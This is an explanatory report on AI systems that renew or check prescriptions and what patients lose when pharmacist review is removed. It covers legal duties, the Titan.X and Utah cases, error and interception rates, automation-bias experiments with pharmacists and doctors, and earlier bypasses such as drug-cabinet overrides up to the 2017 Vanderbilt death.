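# Autonomous AI in prescription renewal and dispensing, and the safeguards lost when pharmacist review is removed

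## The path from prescription to medicine and the checks along it

A prescription medicine normally reaches a patient only after a prescriber has chosen the drug, a pharmacist has judged that it suits the patient, and a further check at the pharmacy has confirmed that the bottle holds what was prescribed. Companies now sell or test artificial intelligence (AI) systems that make some of these decisions, and a few act before any person has looked at the individual case. How much protection a patient loses depends on which checks the software has taken over and which ones people still perform.

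*Renewal* and *dispensing* are separate activities, and either can be automated without the other. Renewal is a new authorisation to continue a medicine the patient already takes, and it normally requires a licensed prescriber. Dispensing is the pharmacy's work of reviewing, preparing, checking and handing over the medicine. News reports often call a renewal a "refill", as in the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). To a pharmacist, a refill is a further supply under an authorisation that has not run out, so it needs no new decision from the prescriber.

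### One prescription, step by step

For example, a doctor might start a 58-year-old woman with high blood pressure on lisinopril, a common drug that relaxes the blood vessels. The doctor has examined her and has her chart and blood tests for kidney function and potassium, both of which lisinopril can disturb. At this point the doctor can easily stop the drug and choose another. However, the doctor may not know what other clinics have prescribed or what she buys over the counter.

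The clinic's software then sends an electronic prescription with the drug, strength, directions, quantity and number of refills. Most of the reasoning stays in the chart. Alan Portnoy, a pharmacist at a drug-database company, explains in Managed Healthcare Executive's *AI can make health system pharmacy faster, safer, smarter* (2026) that a change of medication may sit in a discharge summary or progress note and never appear in the e-prescription. He describes how a hospital that had not yet joined its parent company's record system restarted drugs that his relative's doctor had stopped. Portnoy caught the mistake, but a rehabilitation facility then restarted them again. Nobody exercises clinical judgement during transmission, so the network can reject an incomplete message but will deliver a well-formed prescription for the wrong drug.

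At the pharmacy, a technician typically enters the prescription and a pharmacist carries out the *pharmacist review*, judging whether the prescription is valid, safe and suitable for the patient before supplying the medicine. The pharmacist works from the pharmacy's own profile of the patient, which lists her age, allergies and earlier medicines. Suppose the profile shows that a cardiologist prescribed her spironolactone. Like lisinopril, spironolactone raises potassium, and taking both can be dangerous without blood tests. The pharmacist can question her, telephone the doctor or refuse to fill the prescription.

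Community pharmacists usually lack the blood results they need to judge a dose. Hospital pharmacists are better placed. *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System* lists kidney function and weight among the factors they consider before a dose leaves the pharmacy. But they may have little time to do this. Gui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Construction and refined management of a pre-prescription review system*, put the average pace in large Chinese hospitals at one prescription every 30 seconds.

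A technician or a machine then counts the tablets. Next, someone, often the pharmacist, does the *product check*, comparing the drug, strength, quantity and label with the prescription. This check can catch 40 mg tablets in a vial labelled 10 mg. It would not catch the spironolactone problem, because the vial would contain the tablets that were prescribed. But it is still needed, because even a perfect pharmacist review does not protect against a mix-up at the counting tray. The *Registered pharmacy inspection report* from Britain's pharmacy regulator, the General Pharmaceutical Council (GPhC), describes a service whose prescribing pharmacists work remotely, which helps to ensure that someone other than the prescriber does the final clinical and accuracy checks.

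When the patient collects the medicine, the pharmacist can offer counselling. The patient may mention a potassium-based salt substitute that isn't in her records, and the pharmacist can still withhold the medicine. Afterwards, the doctor usually repeats the blood tests, and the pharmacy can see whether the patient returns for refills on time. Once the refills run out, the renewal request goes to the prescriber, who can require a blood test or a visit first. If software grants the renewal alone, the prescriber loses that opportunity, but every step at the pharmacy remains.

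### What the law requires before supply

CMS, the US federal agency that oversees Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), traces the pharmacist's duties to section 4401 of the Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act of 1990. The act requires a review of the patient's drug therapy before dispensing (prospective drug use review), record-keeping and an offer of counselling.

The detailed regulation, eCFR's *Prospective drug review*, requires screening for seven kinds of problem before each prescription is filled or delivered:

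- two drugs of the same class whose combined dose adds risk, or adds cost without benefit, such as lisinopril with its close relative enalapril;
- a disease that makes the drug unsafe or less effective;
- a harmful interaction with another drug;
- an incorrect dosage;
- an incorrect duration of treatment;
- an allergy;
- abuse or misuse, which includes taking too little.

The regulation defines dosage as the strength multiplied by the quantity dispensed, divided by the days' supply. Ninety 20 mg tablets of lisinopril for 90 days come to 20 mg a day. If a technician types 9 days instead of 90, the result is 200 mg a day, far above any normal dose. But if the doctor meant 10 mg and selected 20 mg, the calculated dose is ordinary, and only someone who knows the patient's history has a reason to question it.

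Pharmacists must also make a reasonable effort to keep a profile of each Medicaid patient that includes diseases, allergies and a full list of medicines. They must offer counselling, which the patient may refuse. Each state decides whether this requirement applies to refills, so a patient refilling a lisinopril prescription may not be offered counselling.

States carried these duties into their general pharmacy rules. Texas did so, according to the Texas Vendor Drug Program's *Prospective Drug Utilization Review*. Another state's regulation, published by Justia, requires a pharmacist to conduct the review before dispensing and adds the "rationale for use" to the list. The federal paragraph on screening, by contrast, does not specify a profession. It calls for "predetermined standards," and software can compare a prescription with a standard.

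British law requires a pharmacist to carry out or supervise dispensing, and Pharmacy Business reports that recent changes loosen this requirement. Since January 2026 pharmacists have been able to authorise staff to hand out checked and bagged prescriptions in the pharmacist's absence. From 10 December 2026 they may also authorise a pharmacy technician to carry out or supervise preparation, dispensing and supply. A duty to supervise allows more delegation than a duty to review every prescription personally, which may be one reason why the largest reported use of automated clinical checks is in Britain.

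### People in, on and out of the loop

Engineers use the image of a loop to describe how closely a person oversees automated decisions. With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself, and a person either watches and can intervene or reviews decisions afterwards. With a *human out of the loop*, no person checks the system's individual decisions before or after they take effect.

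These terms make sense only for one check at a time. If software renewed the lisinopril and no doctor reviewed the decision, the doctor would be out of the loop for the renewal, but a pharmacist who had to approve the supply would still be in the loop for dispensing. Sampling makes the terms harder to apply. If a clinician audits one decision in ten, nobody checks the other nine patients' cases, yet the company can truthfully call the service supervised.

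*Agentic AI* is AI that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using tools such as databases and prescription networks. An agentic renewal system might look up a patient's dispensing history, ask about side effects, assess the answers and send a prescription to the pharmacy. Older pharmacy automation does far less. NHS England's *Meet the robots revolutionising London's pharmacies* (2026) describes two robots at a hospital in Romford that select medicines and send them by conveyor belt to the dispensing pharmacist. A barcode scanner compares codes and blocks a mismatch. An interaction alert displays a warning, and the person who reads it decides what to do.

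The National Association of Boards of Pharmacy (NABP) distinguishes AI from such machinery by its ability to learn, that is, to recognise patterns in data and adapt over time. A system that learns is not necessarily agentic. A model that sorts prescriptions into "pass" and "refer to a pharmacist" has learned from data, but it performs one step in a fixed workflow. Agentic tools in hospital pharmacy can also leave the clinical decision to a person. *Making Automation Smarter*, from Becker's Hospital Review, gives the examples of queuing orders for a pharmacist to review and routing alerts to the right clinician.

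### Which checks software had replaced by December 2026

The physical work is the most automated. Pharmacy Times (2025) reported that Walgreens' robotic hubs fill 60% of prescriptions for about 3,000 of its stores. Barcode scanning also automates part of the product check. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospital pharmacies* reports that 73.6% of American hospitals use machine-readable codes to verify doses during dispensing.

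The Californian start-up Queue automates both filling and the product check in what it calls a fully autonomous pharmacy. According to PYMNTS's *First Fully Robotic Pharmacy Fills a Prescription in Under 60 Seconds*, the machine takes in sealed wholesale bottles and uses computer vision to count and verify tablets for 250 common medicines. Pharmacists still review interactions and counsel patients. A national pharmacy chain is testing a prototype.

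Titan.X, software from the British company Invatech Health, has also replaced pharmacist review on a large scale. It runs inside Titan, a pharmacy record system that handles over 12% of UK prescriptions, according to Bristol24/7. P3pharmacy's *The final frontier* describes two modes. In "assisted" mode, the software checks each prescription and the pharmacist approves it with one click. In "full" mode, the pharmacist no longer sees the prescriptions that qualify. Titan also prints a label only after staff have scanned the right drug, and in most cases pharmacies rely on this scan instead of a final product check. A prescription can therefore pass through the pharmacy without a pharmacist checking either the prescription or the product.

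Invatech's chief executive, writing in Pharmacy Magazine, put the volume at 1.9 million prescriptions in April 2024, with "zero pharmacists involved". That phrase refers to the route of an individual prescription; a pharmacist must still audit a sample from each burst of work, which lasts up to four hours, before the next can begin. Later samples are smaller if the results are good. Only the sampled prescriptions have a human on the loop. The figures are the company's own, and its error rate of one in a million counts only reported errors.

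The software learned from millions of records of how pharmacists handled incoming prescriptions. It predicts what a typical pharmacist would do, which is a lower standard than what a careful pharmacist with full information should do. Where pharmacists habitually miss a problem, the records contain no intervention to learn from. Invatech limits this risk by always sending controlled drugs, anticoagulants, cancer drugs and many other categories to a pharmacist, along with any item that has an interaction or a note asking for review. Lisinopril is not in any category the company names, so a routine repeat could plausibly go through without a pharmacist seeing it. The spironolactone should send it to a pharmacist because the two drugs interact, provided the pharmacy's record contains both.

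Titan.X is unlikely to remain unusual. A supplier of dispensing technology told Pharmacy Magazine that some systems already use AI to decide which repeat prescriptions need a pharmacist's check. Pharmacy Business' *TitanUp 26* reports that more than 1,500 pharmacies used Titan by 2026, and that Invatech predicted the next version would manage up to 90% of clinical checks. In trials, the first version had removed 70% of them.

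The profession's own bodies are more cautious. GPhC's *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in pharmacy* (2026) lists clinical checks among the possible uses of AI but states that AI should not replace professional judgement. Chemist+Druggist's *PDA releases guidance on AI usage in pharmacies* reports that the Pharmacists' Defence Association recommends a "Professional-in-the-Loop" approach. If a prescription never reaches the screen, the pharmacist seems to exercise no judgement over it beyond the earlier decision to switch the system on.

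Some American hospitals have removed pharmacist review of certain drug orders without using AI. Their record software "autoverifies" these orders by following rules that the hospital sets. *A ‘catch-22’ in hospital drug autoverification*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that a growing number of hospitals do this, and that the pharmacists' society that studied the practice found no industry-wide guideline for it. In *Analysis of Auto-Verified Medication Orders*, Babcock and Nelson compared autoverified urgent orders at Vanderbilt University Medical Center with orders that pharmacists had verified, to estimate the time saved.

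The Chongqing hospital that Gui and colleagues studied uses both rules and machine learning to check prescriptions earlier, before the doctor signs. Prescriptions that the software classifies as reasonable go straight to signature. Doctors change the flagged ones or send them to a pharmacist, and this added human review raised the share of reasonable prescriptions from 96.35% to 99.94%. According to *Performance of large language models in prescription review*, China's national standard still requires every prescription to be reviewed and approved before dispensing. *Artificial intelligence-based internet hospital pharmacy services in China* describes an online hospital that meets this standard with an AI screen, then a pharmacist's review, then a second check at dispensing.

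Elsewhere, pharmacists still make the decision, even where the technology looks more radical. Singapore's National University Health System uses AI to flag risky hospital orders, but pharmacists quoted in Lianhe Zaobao's *医院用AI简化药务流程 药剂师可专注高值照护* say the output is for reference only. In November 2026, Estonia's government approved a bill for robotic pharmacies with no pharmacist on site. Under the bill, which parliament has not yet passed, a pharmacist would speak to each customer by video and authorise the supply, according to Tech.eu's *Estonia approves 24/7 robotic pharmacies, paving the way for a European first* (2026).

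Utah is testing AI in the prescriber's role and has waived the rules that reserve prescribing for licensed people. AI systems there renew prescriptions and, for acne, write first ones, while doctors' review is being reduced in stages. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that the best-known system, Doctronic, still needed a doctor's approval for every renewal in October 2026. The Utah pilots keep pharmacist review. In Britain, Titan.X checks prescriptions that a prescriber has already issued. By early December 2026, no publicly documented service in any country had removed both the prescriber's and the pharmacist's checks from the same prescription.

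## What pharmacists catch, what they miss, and how well they check an AI

When software replaces a pharmacist's check, patients lose protection against the problems that the pharmacist would have caught and the software misses. Researchers have measured two rates that help estimate this loss. The *interception rate* is the share of prescriptions on which a pharmacist notices a problem and acts on it, and it mainly reflects pharmacist review. The *dispensing error rate* is the share of filled prescriptions that differ from the prescriber's order when they leave the pharmacy, and it mainly reflects filling, labelling and the product check.

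In the lisinopril example, a call to the doctor about spironolactone counts as an interception, and putting 40 mg tablets in a vial labelled 10 mg counts as a dispensing error. If the pharmacy dispenses both drugs with the right count and labels but nobody mentions potassium, the case appears in neither rate.

### Problems that pharmacists intercept

Community pharmacists usually intervene on 0.5% to 9.0% of prescriptions, according to *The Practice Guidelines for Multidose Drug Dispensing Need Revision*. *Pharmacists' Interventions on Electronic Prescriptions from Various Specialty Wards* reports 11,922 interventions on 357,760 prescriptions in a year at a public hospital in Malaysia, a rate of 3.3%. Prescribers accepted 95.5% of the interventions, which suggests that most were reasonable, although a busy doctor may also agree to a change that makes little difference.

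Many pharmacist interventions have nothing to do with clinical danger. The multidose study looked at patients whose tablets the pharmacy packs in advance by time of day, and found problems on 11.3% of their prescriptions. The most common were expired prescriptions, drug shortages and missing signatures. Pharmacists clarified or corrected most of the problems with the medicines themselves, but supplied most of the formally invalid prescriptions anyway. They withheld a medicine in response to only 5% of the problems. An earlier Danish study of similar patients found a rate of 0.85%, largely because it counted every fortnightly order, while the multidose study counted only the times a pharmacist had a changed prescription to check.

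El Hajj, Asiri and colleagues (2025), in *Medication errors in community pharmacies*, reviewed 73 studies from around the world and had the same problem on a larger scale. In Europe and central Asia alone, rates of prescribing error ranged from 0.062% in a British study to 32.84% in a Polish one. The British figure comes from incident forms that pharmacy staff filled in. The Polish researchers checked children's prescriptions themselves and counted faults such as a missing dose.

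Few of these studies graded severity, but three that did allow a rough comparison. In the British study, about 63% of the reported problems were serious or very serious. A three-day review in 12 Irish pharmacies found 100 times as many errors per item (6.2%), but only 2.4% of them were serious. In a third study, four British pharmacies queried 93 of 5,004 prescriptions and considered 20 of the queries serious. Serious problems therefore came to roughly 4, 15 and 40 per 10,000 items or prescriptions, a tenfold range, while the overall rates differ a hundredfold. The studies are old and used different severity scales, so these figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates. Still, much of the disagreement between studies seems to come from which minor faults they count.

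An interception rate also excludes errors the pharmacist missed. One American team in the review examined 3,850 electronic prescriptions retrospectively and found errors in 11.7% of them. About a third of those errors could have injured the patient. The 11.7% rate is higher than pharmacists usually record, so they probably miss some problems and fix others without writing them down.

### Errors that leave the pharmacy

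The classic measurement of dispensing errors is the *National Observational Study of Prescription Accuracy and Safety in 50 Pharmacies*, which Flynn and colleagues published in 2003. They used direct observation, which Pharmacy Times (2003) describes as the most accurate method. Observers watch staff work and compare what they filled with what the prescriber ordered, so they can record errors that no staff member noticed. A preliminary report available from The Center for Health Design distinguished errors from "near-errors", which staff caught and corrected before dispensing.

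The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority reports that observers found 77 errors in 4,481 prescriptions, a rate of 1.7%. Chains and independent pharmacies had nearly the same error rate. The most common errors were wrong quantities and wrong label instructions.

Other methods produce very different figures. The Swedish figure below comes from *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and reported dispensing errors*, and the others come from the studies that El Hajj and colleagues reviewed.

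| Setting | How researchers learned of errors | Errors per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 US chain pharmacies, 2007 | Undercover shoppers with test prescriptions | 2,200 |
| 11 UK pharmacies, 2005–06 | Comparison of dispensed items with prescriptions | 332 |
| 50 US pharmacies, 2000–01 | Direct observation | 172 |
| 35 UK pharmacies, 2001 | Staff reports | 4.0 |
| Swedish pharmacies, 2007 | Staff reports, required by law | 1.5 |
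| 40 Danish pharmacies, 2004 | Staff reports | 1.4 |

The observed American rate is more than 100 times the reported Swedish one. Greater care in Swedish pharmacies may well explain some of the difference, but hardly all of it. Staff can report only the errors they discover, and reporting takes time and can bring blame. Invatech's one-in-a-million figure for Titan.X is also based on reported errors, so it is best compared with the bottom rows of the table, allowing for the different kind of check. It is a poor guide to the rate an observer would find.

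The error rate also depends on the denominator. If one of a patient's ten medicines is wrong, the rate is 10% when counted by item and 100% when counted by patient. *The Dispensing Error Rate in an App-Based, Semaglutide-Supported Weight-Loss Service* describes a 2024 meta-analysis of 62 studies that found a pooled error rate of 1.6%, with individual studies ranging from 0 to 33%. The type of denominator contributed most to that range.

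Differences in how studies define an error explain much of the remaining variation in error rates. In the undercover test, trained shoppers each presented a new prescription for one of five drugs while hidden television cameras recorded the visit. AHRQ PSNet's *Dispensing errors and counseling quality in 100 pharmacies* (2010) reports an error rate of 22% and that pharmacists counselled only 27% of the shoppers. But the most common error was a wrong instruction, and only three of the 22 errors could have caused harm. With some drugs, errors that look small do serious harm. Another study in the review followed 73 people taking carbidopa-levodopa, a Parkinson's drug sold in quick-release and slow-release forms. Pharmacies made errors for eight of them, typically by swapping the forms, and everyone who took the wrong form suffered ill effects.

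### Workload, vigilance and dismissed warnings

*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average American community pharmacy dispensed about 1,215 prescriptions a week in 2022, and that pharmacists spend between 30% and 48% of their time verifying them. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (Tsai, Kim and colleagues, 2025) notes that almost a third of community pharmacists work alone, and that three-quarters of community pharmacists in a national survey had experienced burnout. A pharmacist comparing tablets with a picture is often also checking interactions, counts and directions. Each interruption can make them lose their place, though that effect is hard to separate from the general pressure of work.

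Even without interruptions, people's attention to a repetitive task fades. Psychologists call this a loss of *vigilance*, and their explanations include fatigue, having too much to process, and mind-wandering caused by monotony. An AI that removes work should help if the cause is overload, but if it is monotony, asking a pharmacist to confirm the output of a machine that is nearly always right could make the problem worse.

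*Performance evaluation of a prescription medication image classification model* cites a simulation in which unaided checkers caught between 88.2% and 94.2% of wrongly filled prescriptions. Wrong fills are rarer in real work, so checkers have less reason to expect them.

The Chicago Tribune tested pharmacist review in 2016. According to ProPublica, researchers helped the reporters choose pairs of drugs that are dangerous together, and a doctor agreed to write the prescriptions. The reporters took them to 255 pharmacies in the Chicago area. Mukherjee and Leaf (2017) report in Fortune that 52% of the pharmacies sold the drugs without a warning. The failure rate was almost a third at Walgreens and 63% at CVS. *Chicago pharmacies often sell risky drug combinations without warning customers*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that independent pharmacies did worst, at 72%.

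Muckraker Farm's *Pharmacies miss half of dangerous drug combinations* (2016) quotes the Tribune's account of one visit. A reporter handed a CVS pharmacy prescriptions for clarithromycin, an antibiotic, and simvastatin, which lowers cholesterol. Together they can destroy muscle tissue and cause fatal kidney failure. The pharmacy packaged and sold them within minutes. The same customer had presented both prescriptions at once, so a gap in the records cannot explain the missed interaction. The reporters chose drug pairs that deserved a warning, so the 52% miss rate applies to those pairs and does not estimate how often pharmacists miss problems in general.

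Staff can override the software's interaction alerts. If most alerts concern trivial risks, or risks the doctor is already managing, overriding becomes a habit and staff may dismiss a serious warning too. The Tribune's shoppers could not see whether an alert had failed to appear or someone had dismissed it. CVS upgraded the alert system in its 9,700 stores after the investigation, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Pharmacy chains update safety protocols for drug interactions*, so it evidently thought its software was part of the problem. The American Pharmacists Association replied in *My letter to the Chicago Tribune* that the story showed what keeps pharmacists from delivering on their potential.

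Staff are right to override irrelevant alerts, so a high override rate does not prove carelessness. A more informative measure is how often they override alerts that should have stopped the supply, which requires someone to review the individual cases afterward.

### Pharmacists checking an AI that checks tablets

Human review of an AI also carries the risk of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. A group at the University of Michigan has studied this bias in pharmacists. The group's AI predicts which product is in a vial from a photograph of the tablets, so it assists with the product check, not with pharmacist review.

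Lester and colleagues asked 30 pharmacists to compare photographs of filled vials with reference images and to accept or reject each one. Each pharmacist checked 100 vials alone and 100 with advice from an AI. Half saw a "black-box" version that showed only whether the imprint, colour, shape and score line matched. The other half also saw a chart of how certain the model was. In each set of 100 vials, 24 held the wrong medicine. The AI gave bad advice on 18 of the 100, rejecting 16 correct vials and approving two wrong ones.

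| What the AI advised | Correct decisions, black-box AI | Correct decisions, AI showing uncertainty | Correct decisions, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject a wrong vial (good advice) | 91.8% | 96.1% | 81.2% |
| Accept a wrong vial (bad advice) | 76.7% | 83.3% | 81.2% |
| Accept a correct vial (good advice) | 99.2% | 94.1% | 94.6% |
| Reject a correct vial (bad advice) | 81.2% | 86.2% | 94.6% |

Working alone, the pharmacists let through almost one wrong vial in five, and correct AI warnings cut that by more than half. The second row matters most for safety, because it shows what happens when the AI approves the wrong medicine. Lester and colleagues conclude that showing the AI's uncertainty protected pharmacists from this error. But there were only two such vials and 15 pharmacists in each group, so each percentage is based on 30 decisions. Pharmacists caught the error in 23 of those decisions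 with one version and 25 with the other. A difference of two decisions is too small to show that the chart protects pharmacists or that the black-box version does harm. The last row is more reliable because it covers 240 decisions in each group. When the AI wrongly flagged a correct vial, pharmacists often rejected it, which takes extra time but does not give a patient the wrong medicine.

Tsai and colleagues tracked the eyes of the same pharmacists. With the AI present, 19% to 26% of their fixations moved to its output, but they still looked most at the tablets. They did not simply defer to the AI, since they spent longer on the photograph of the filled vial when the advice was wrong, a median of 1.30 seconds against 0.81. However, 16 of the 18 pieces of bad advice were false alarms, which give a checker a reason to look again, as false approvals do not.

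The pharmacists also rated their trust in the AI after each vial. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Marshall and colleagues, 2025) found that trust fell more after an error than it rose after a correct prediction. In a follow-up with 50 pharmacists, *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026), trust rose by about 3 points on a 100-point scale after a correct prediction and fell by almost 16 after a wrong one. The AI's prediction appeared either from the start or only when it disagreed with a decision the pharmacist had already made. Trust changed most when the AI disagreed. The paper doesn't report accuracy, so it leaves open which arrangement catches more wrong vials.

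These experiments probably overstate how well pharmacists catch an AI's errors in practice. The software showed the pharmacists after every vial whether they had been right, so they learned quickly that the AI was fallible. Working pharmacists seldom get such feedback. The researchers had also selected images so that the AI would err often. Its accuracy on ordinary images was about 98.5%, so a pharmacist checking it would see long runs of good advice and might become less vigilant.

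### Doctors and language models

Renewal systems and automated clinical checks produce assessments of patients, which are harder to verify than a tablet's appearance. The closest experiments have tested doctors making diagnoses with a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 and summarised in NEJM Clinician. The 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, and each worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group received sound suggestions, while the other received suggestions into which the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors. About 70% of the doctors consulted the model. Those who received the flawed advice reasoned significantly worse, even though they had been trained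 in AI and did not have to consult the model.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) examined what persuades doctors to change their minds. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone, then saw the model's answer with its cited sources and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

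In 48 cases, the doctor's initial answer was right and the model's was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported the model's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where a citation seemed to support it. The numbers are small, but they suggest that citations help reviewers accept good advice and also make bad advice harder to resist. An AI that sends a pharmacist a sourced reason for every approval might have the same effect.

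Older kinds of AI mislead clinicians too. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 American clinicians to treat patients with acute breathing failure. On conditions the model tended to get wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time on their own and 50% of the time when they saw its predictions. The researchers hid these predictions from a second group of clinicians and told them that the model was leaving the decision to them. Accuracy only partly recovered, and this group more often withheld a treatment the patient needed. Handing doubtful cases to a person is a common safeguard, but in this study the handover itself changed how clinicians decided.

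The most dramatic figures come from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. However, the researchers had made the first ten suggestions right, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 wrong, an error rate that few hospitals would accept in a tool they used.

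A reviewer who agrees with a wrong AI may have been wrong without it too. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 readings with AI help. The AI was wrong in 120 of them, and in 93 of those the pathologist gave the same wrong answer. In 81 of the 93, the same pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. In only 12 did the pathologist give up a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one. The other 81 suggest that people and machines often fail on the same hard cases, which is a different weakness of human review.

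The size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and the reviewer's accountability, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors saw ChatGPT's advice on six cases, three of them with planted errors. The group that also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each answer scored 7.6 percentage points higher on reasoning. Three other language models had produced the ratings, so the ratings would help less where all the models made the same mistake.

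There is less evidence from ordinary clinical work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help were statistically indistinguishable from those of doctors who had none. This suggests that the doctors did not copy the chatbot wholesale, but it does not show how they behaved when the chatbot was wrong.

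### Whether a reviewer who approves nearly everything adds safety

A sceptic could argue from these findings that human review is a formality that adds delay and expense and gives the company someone to blame. Pharmacists approve the great majority of prescriptions, including many they know to be formally invalid. They missed half of the Tribune's dangerous pairs, and clinicians often follow incorrect advice from an AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) lends this view some support, summarising three randomised studies in which doctors working with a language model did not reliably outperform the model alone.

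Those trials scored the general quality of diagnosis or management, but a reviewer with a veto has the narrower job of stopping *unsafe approvals*. An unsafe approval is a decision to supply a medicine that a competent reviewer with full information would have stopped. A reviewer who makes a few needless objections and blocks one lethal drug combination may save a life without changing the average score.

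How well a reviewer checks an AI cannot be judged from their approval rate without knowing how many of the cases were unsafe. Suppose that 50 of every 10,000 renewals an AI approves are unsafe. A perfect reviewer would reject those 50 and approve 99.5% of the renewals, one who caught half of them would approve 99.75%, and one who never looked would approve 100%. All three could look as if they approve everything automatically, although the perfect reviewer prevents 50 unsafe supplies and the one who never looked prevents none.

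The sceptic has a stronger argument that the reviewer would not catch the cases that matter. The lung pathology trial shows how this can happen. If a person and a machine work from the same evidence and find the same cases hard, even a conscientious reviewer adds little protection, because both tend to miss the same errors. In the Michigan experiment, the pharmacists caught 48 of the 60 wrong vials that the AI had approved. They could do so because they had the photograph and did not depend on the AI's verdict. A pharmacist reviewing an AI's renewal is similarly useful when the pharmacy's records or the patient at the counter provide information the AI didn't have. A pharmacist who sees only the AI's summary is much less able to catch its errors.

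Defenders of review reply that rare catches may be the severe ones. The older British and Irish studies lend this some support, because the study with the lowest interception rate had the highest proportion of serious problems. That pattern could come from the reporting, though, since staff who fill in forms may leave out trivial problems. But even the lowest estimate, 4 serious problems per 10,000, would mean about one every two weeks at an average American pharmacy, and the highest would mean about five a week. By contrast, El Hajj and colleagues' review includes an American collection of 531,555 error reports, of which only 0.05% involved harm. Those were dispensing errors, and many never reached a patient, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if nobody questioned a dangerous prescription.

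Better data could settle the dispute for a given service. Its operator would record every AI approval that a reviewer overturned, and clinicians who did not know who had made which decision would grade how much harm each approval might have done. A separate panel with the full medical records would re-examine a random sample of the cases the reviewer let through, to find errors the reviewer missed. The operator would also count the good renewals that the reviewer delayed or refused, because running out of blood-pressure tablets can also harm a patient. Planting known errors in the reviewer's queue would give answers sooner, as long as they were rare enough not to make the reviewer more vigilant.

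The number of cases would have to be large. If a reviewer makes 4 serious catches per 10,000 decisions, it takes about 7,500 decisions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A few hundred reviewed renewals without a serious catch would be expected whether the reviewer was useless or very good.

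## Earlier cases in which pharmacist review was bypassed or delegated

Hospitals and pharmacies were working without some of the pharmacist's checks long before anyone tried AI renewals. The table lists four such arrangements, which are the closest available evidence of what happens when pharmacists do fewer of the checks.

| Arrangement | Check removed | What remained | What researchers measured |
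|---|---|---|---|
| Override at a hospital drug cabinet | Pharmacist review before a nurse takes the drug | The nurse's own checks and, usually, a doctor's order | Override rates and reported errors |
| Autoverification | Pharmacist review of selected hospital orders | The prescriber, the software's rules and the nurse | Mainly time and cost |
| Technician checking | The pharmacist's product check | Pharmacist review, and a product check by a technician | Technicians' accuracy against pharmacists' |
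| Automated screening in Chinese hospitals | Advance pharmacist review of prescriptions that pass the rules | The prescriber and the dispensary | How many flagged prescriptions the hospital stopped |

### Overrides at hospital drug cabinets

An automated dispensing cabinet stores drugs on a hospital ward and controls access to them by computer. A nurse normally opens the patient's profile, which limits the choice to drugs a pharmacist has approved for that patient. An *override*, intended for emergencies, lets the nurse take a drug before a pharmacist has reviewed the order.

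Automatic dispensing cabinets can reduce dispensing errors. *Reducing Medication Errors by Adopting Automatic Dispensing Cabinets in Critical Care Units* reports eight dispensing errors in about 207,000 dispensations before the cabinets were installed and none in an estimated 215,000 afterwards. Errors in giving the drugs to patients did not fall (17 before, 22 after).

Overrides are a small share of cabinet use. Drug Topics reports an override rate of 0.78% at one health system in the first quarter of its 2022 fiscal year, and staff there had linked only 32.5% of the overrides to an order. If the rate counts drug removals, 10,000 removals would include 78 overrides, about 53 of them with no order attached. Many of those are probably gaps in the paperwork, but the records do not show which drugs no doctor had ordered. AHRQ PSNet reports that many overrides in a children's emergency department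 were not urgent and that staff could have avoided them.

The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority analysed 583 reports of events involving overrides of various technologies. Cabinets were involved in 77% of them, and 26.4% involved at least one high-alert drug (one that is especially dangerous when misused). Nobody knows how many overrides went unreported, so these figures don't show how often an override leads to an error, or how much riskier it is than an ordinary removal.

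### The death at Vanderbilt in 2017

The best-documented override error killed Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. In January 2019, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a nonprofit that collects error reports from health workers, published the fullest account of the steps that led to her death, *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider*.

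Murphey was waiting for a scan on 26 December 2017 and asked for something to ease her claustrophobia. Her doctor ordered Versed, a brand of the sedative midazolam, and a pharmacist approved the order within minutes. A nurse, RaDonda Vaught, agreed to give the drug on her way to another task. She was also training a new colleague.

At the cabinet, Vaught opened Murphey's profile and typed "VE". Nothing came up because the cabinet was searching by generic name and listed the drug as midazolam. She switched to override, typed "VE" again and took the first drug on the list. It was vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. A red box on the screen warned that the drug should be accompanied by an urgent order, but the cabinet opened anyway. The hospital classed vecuronium as a high-alert drug but had set no special precautions for removing it by override.

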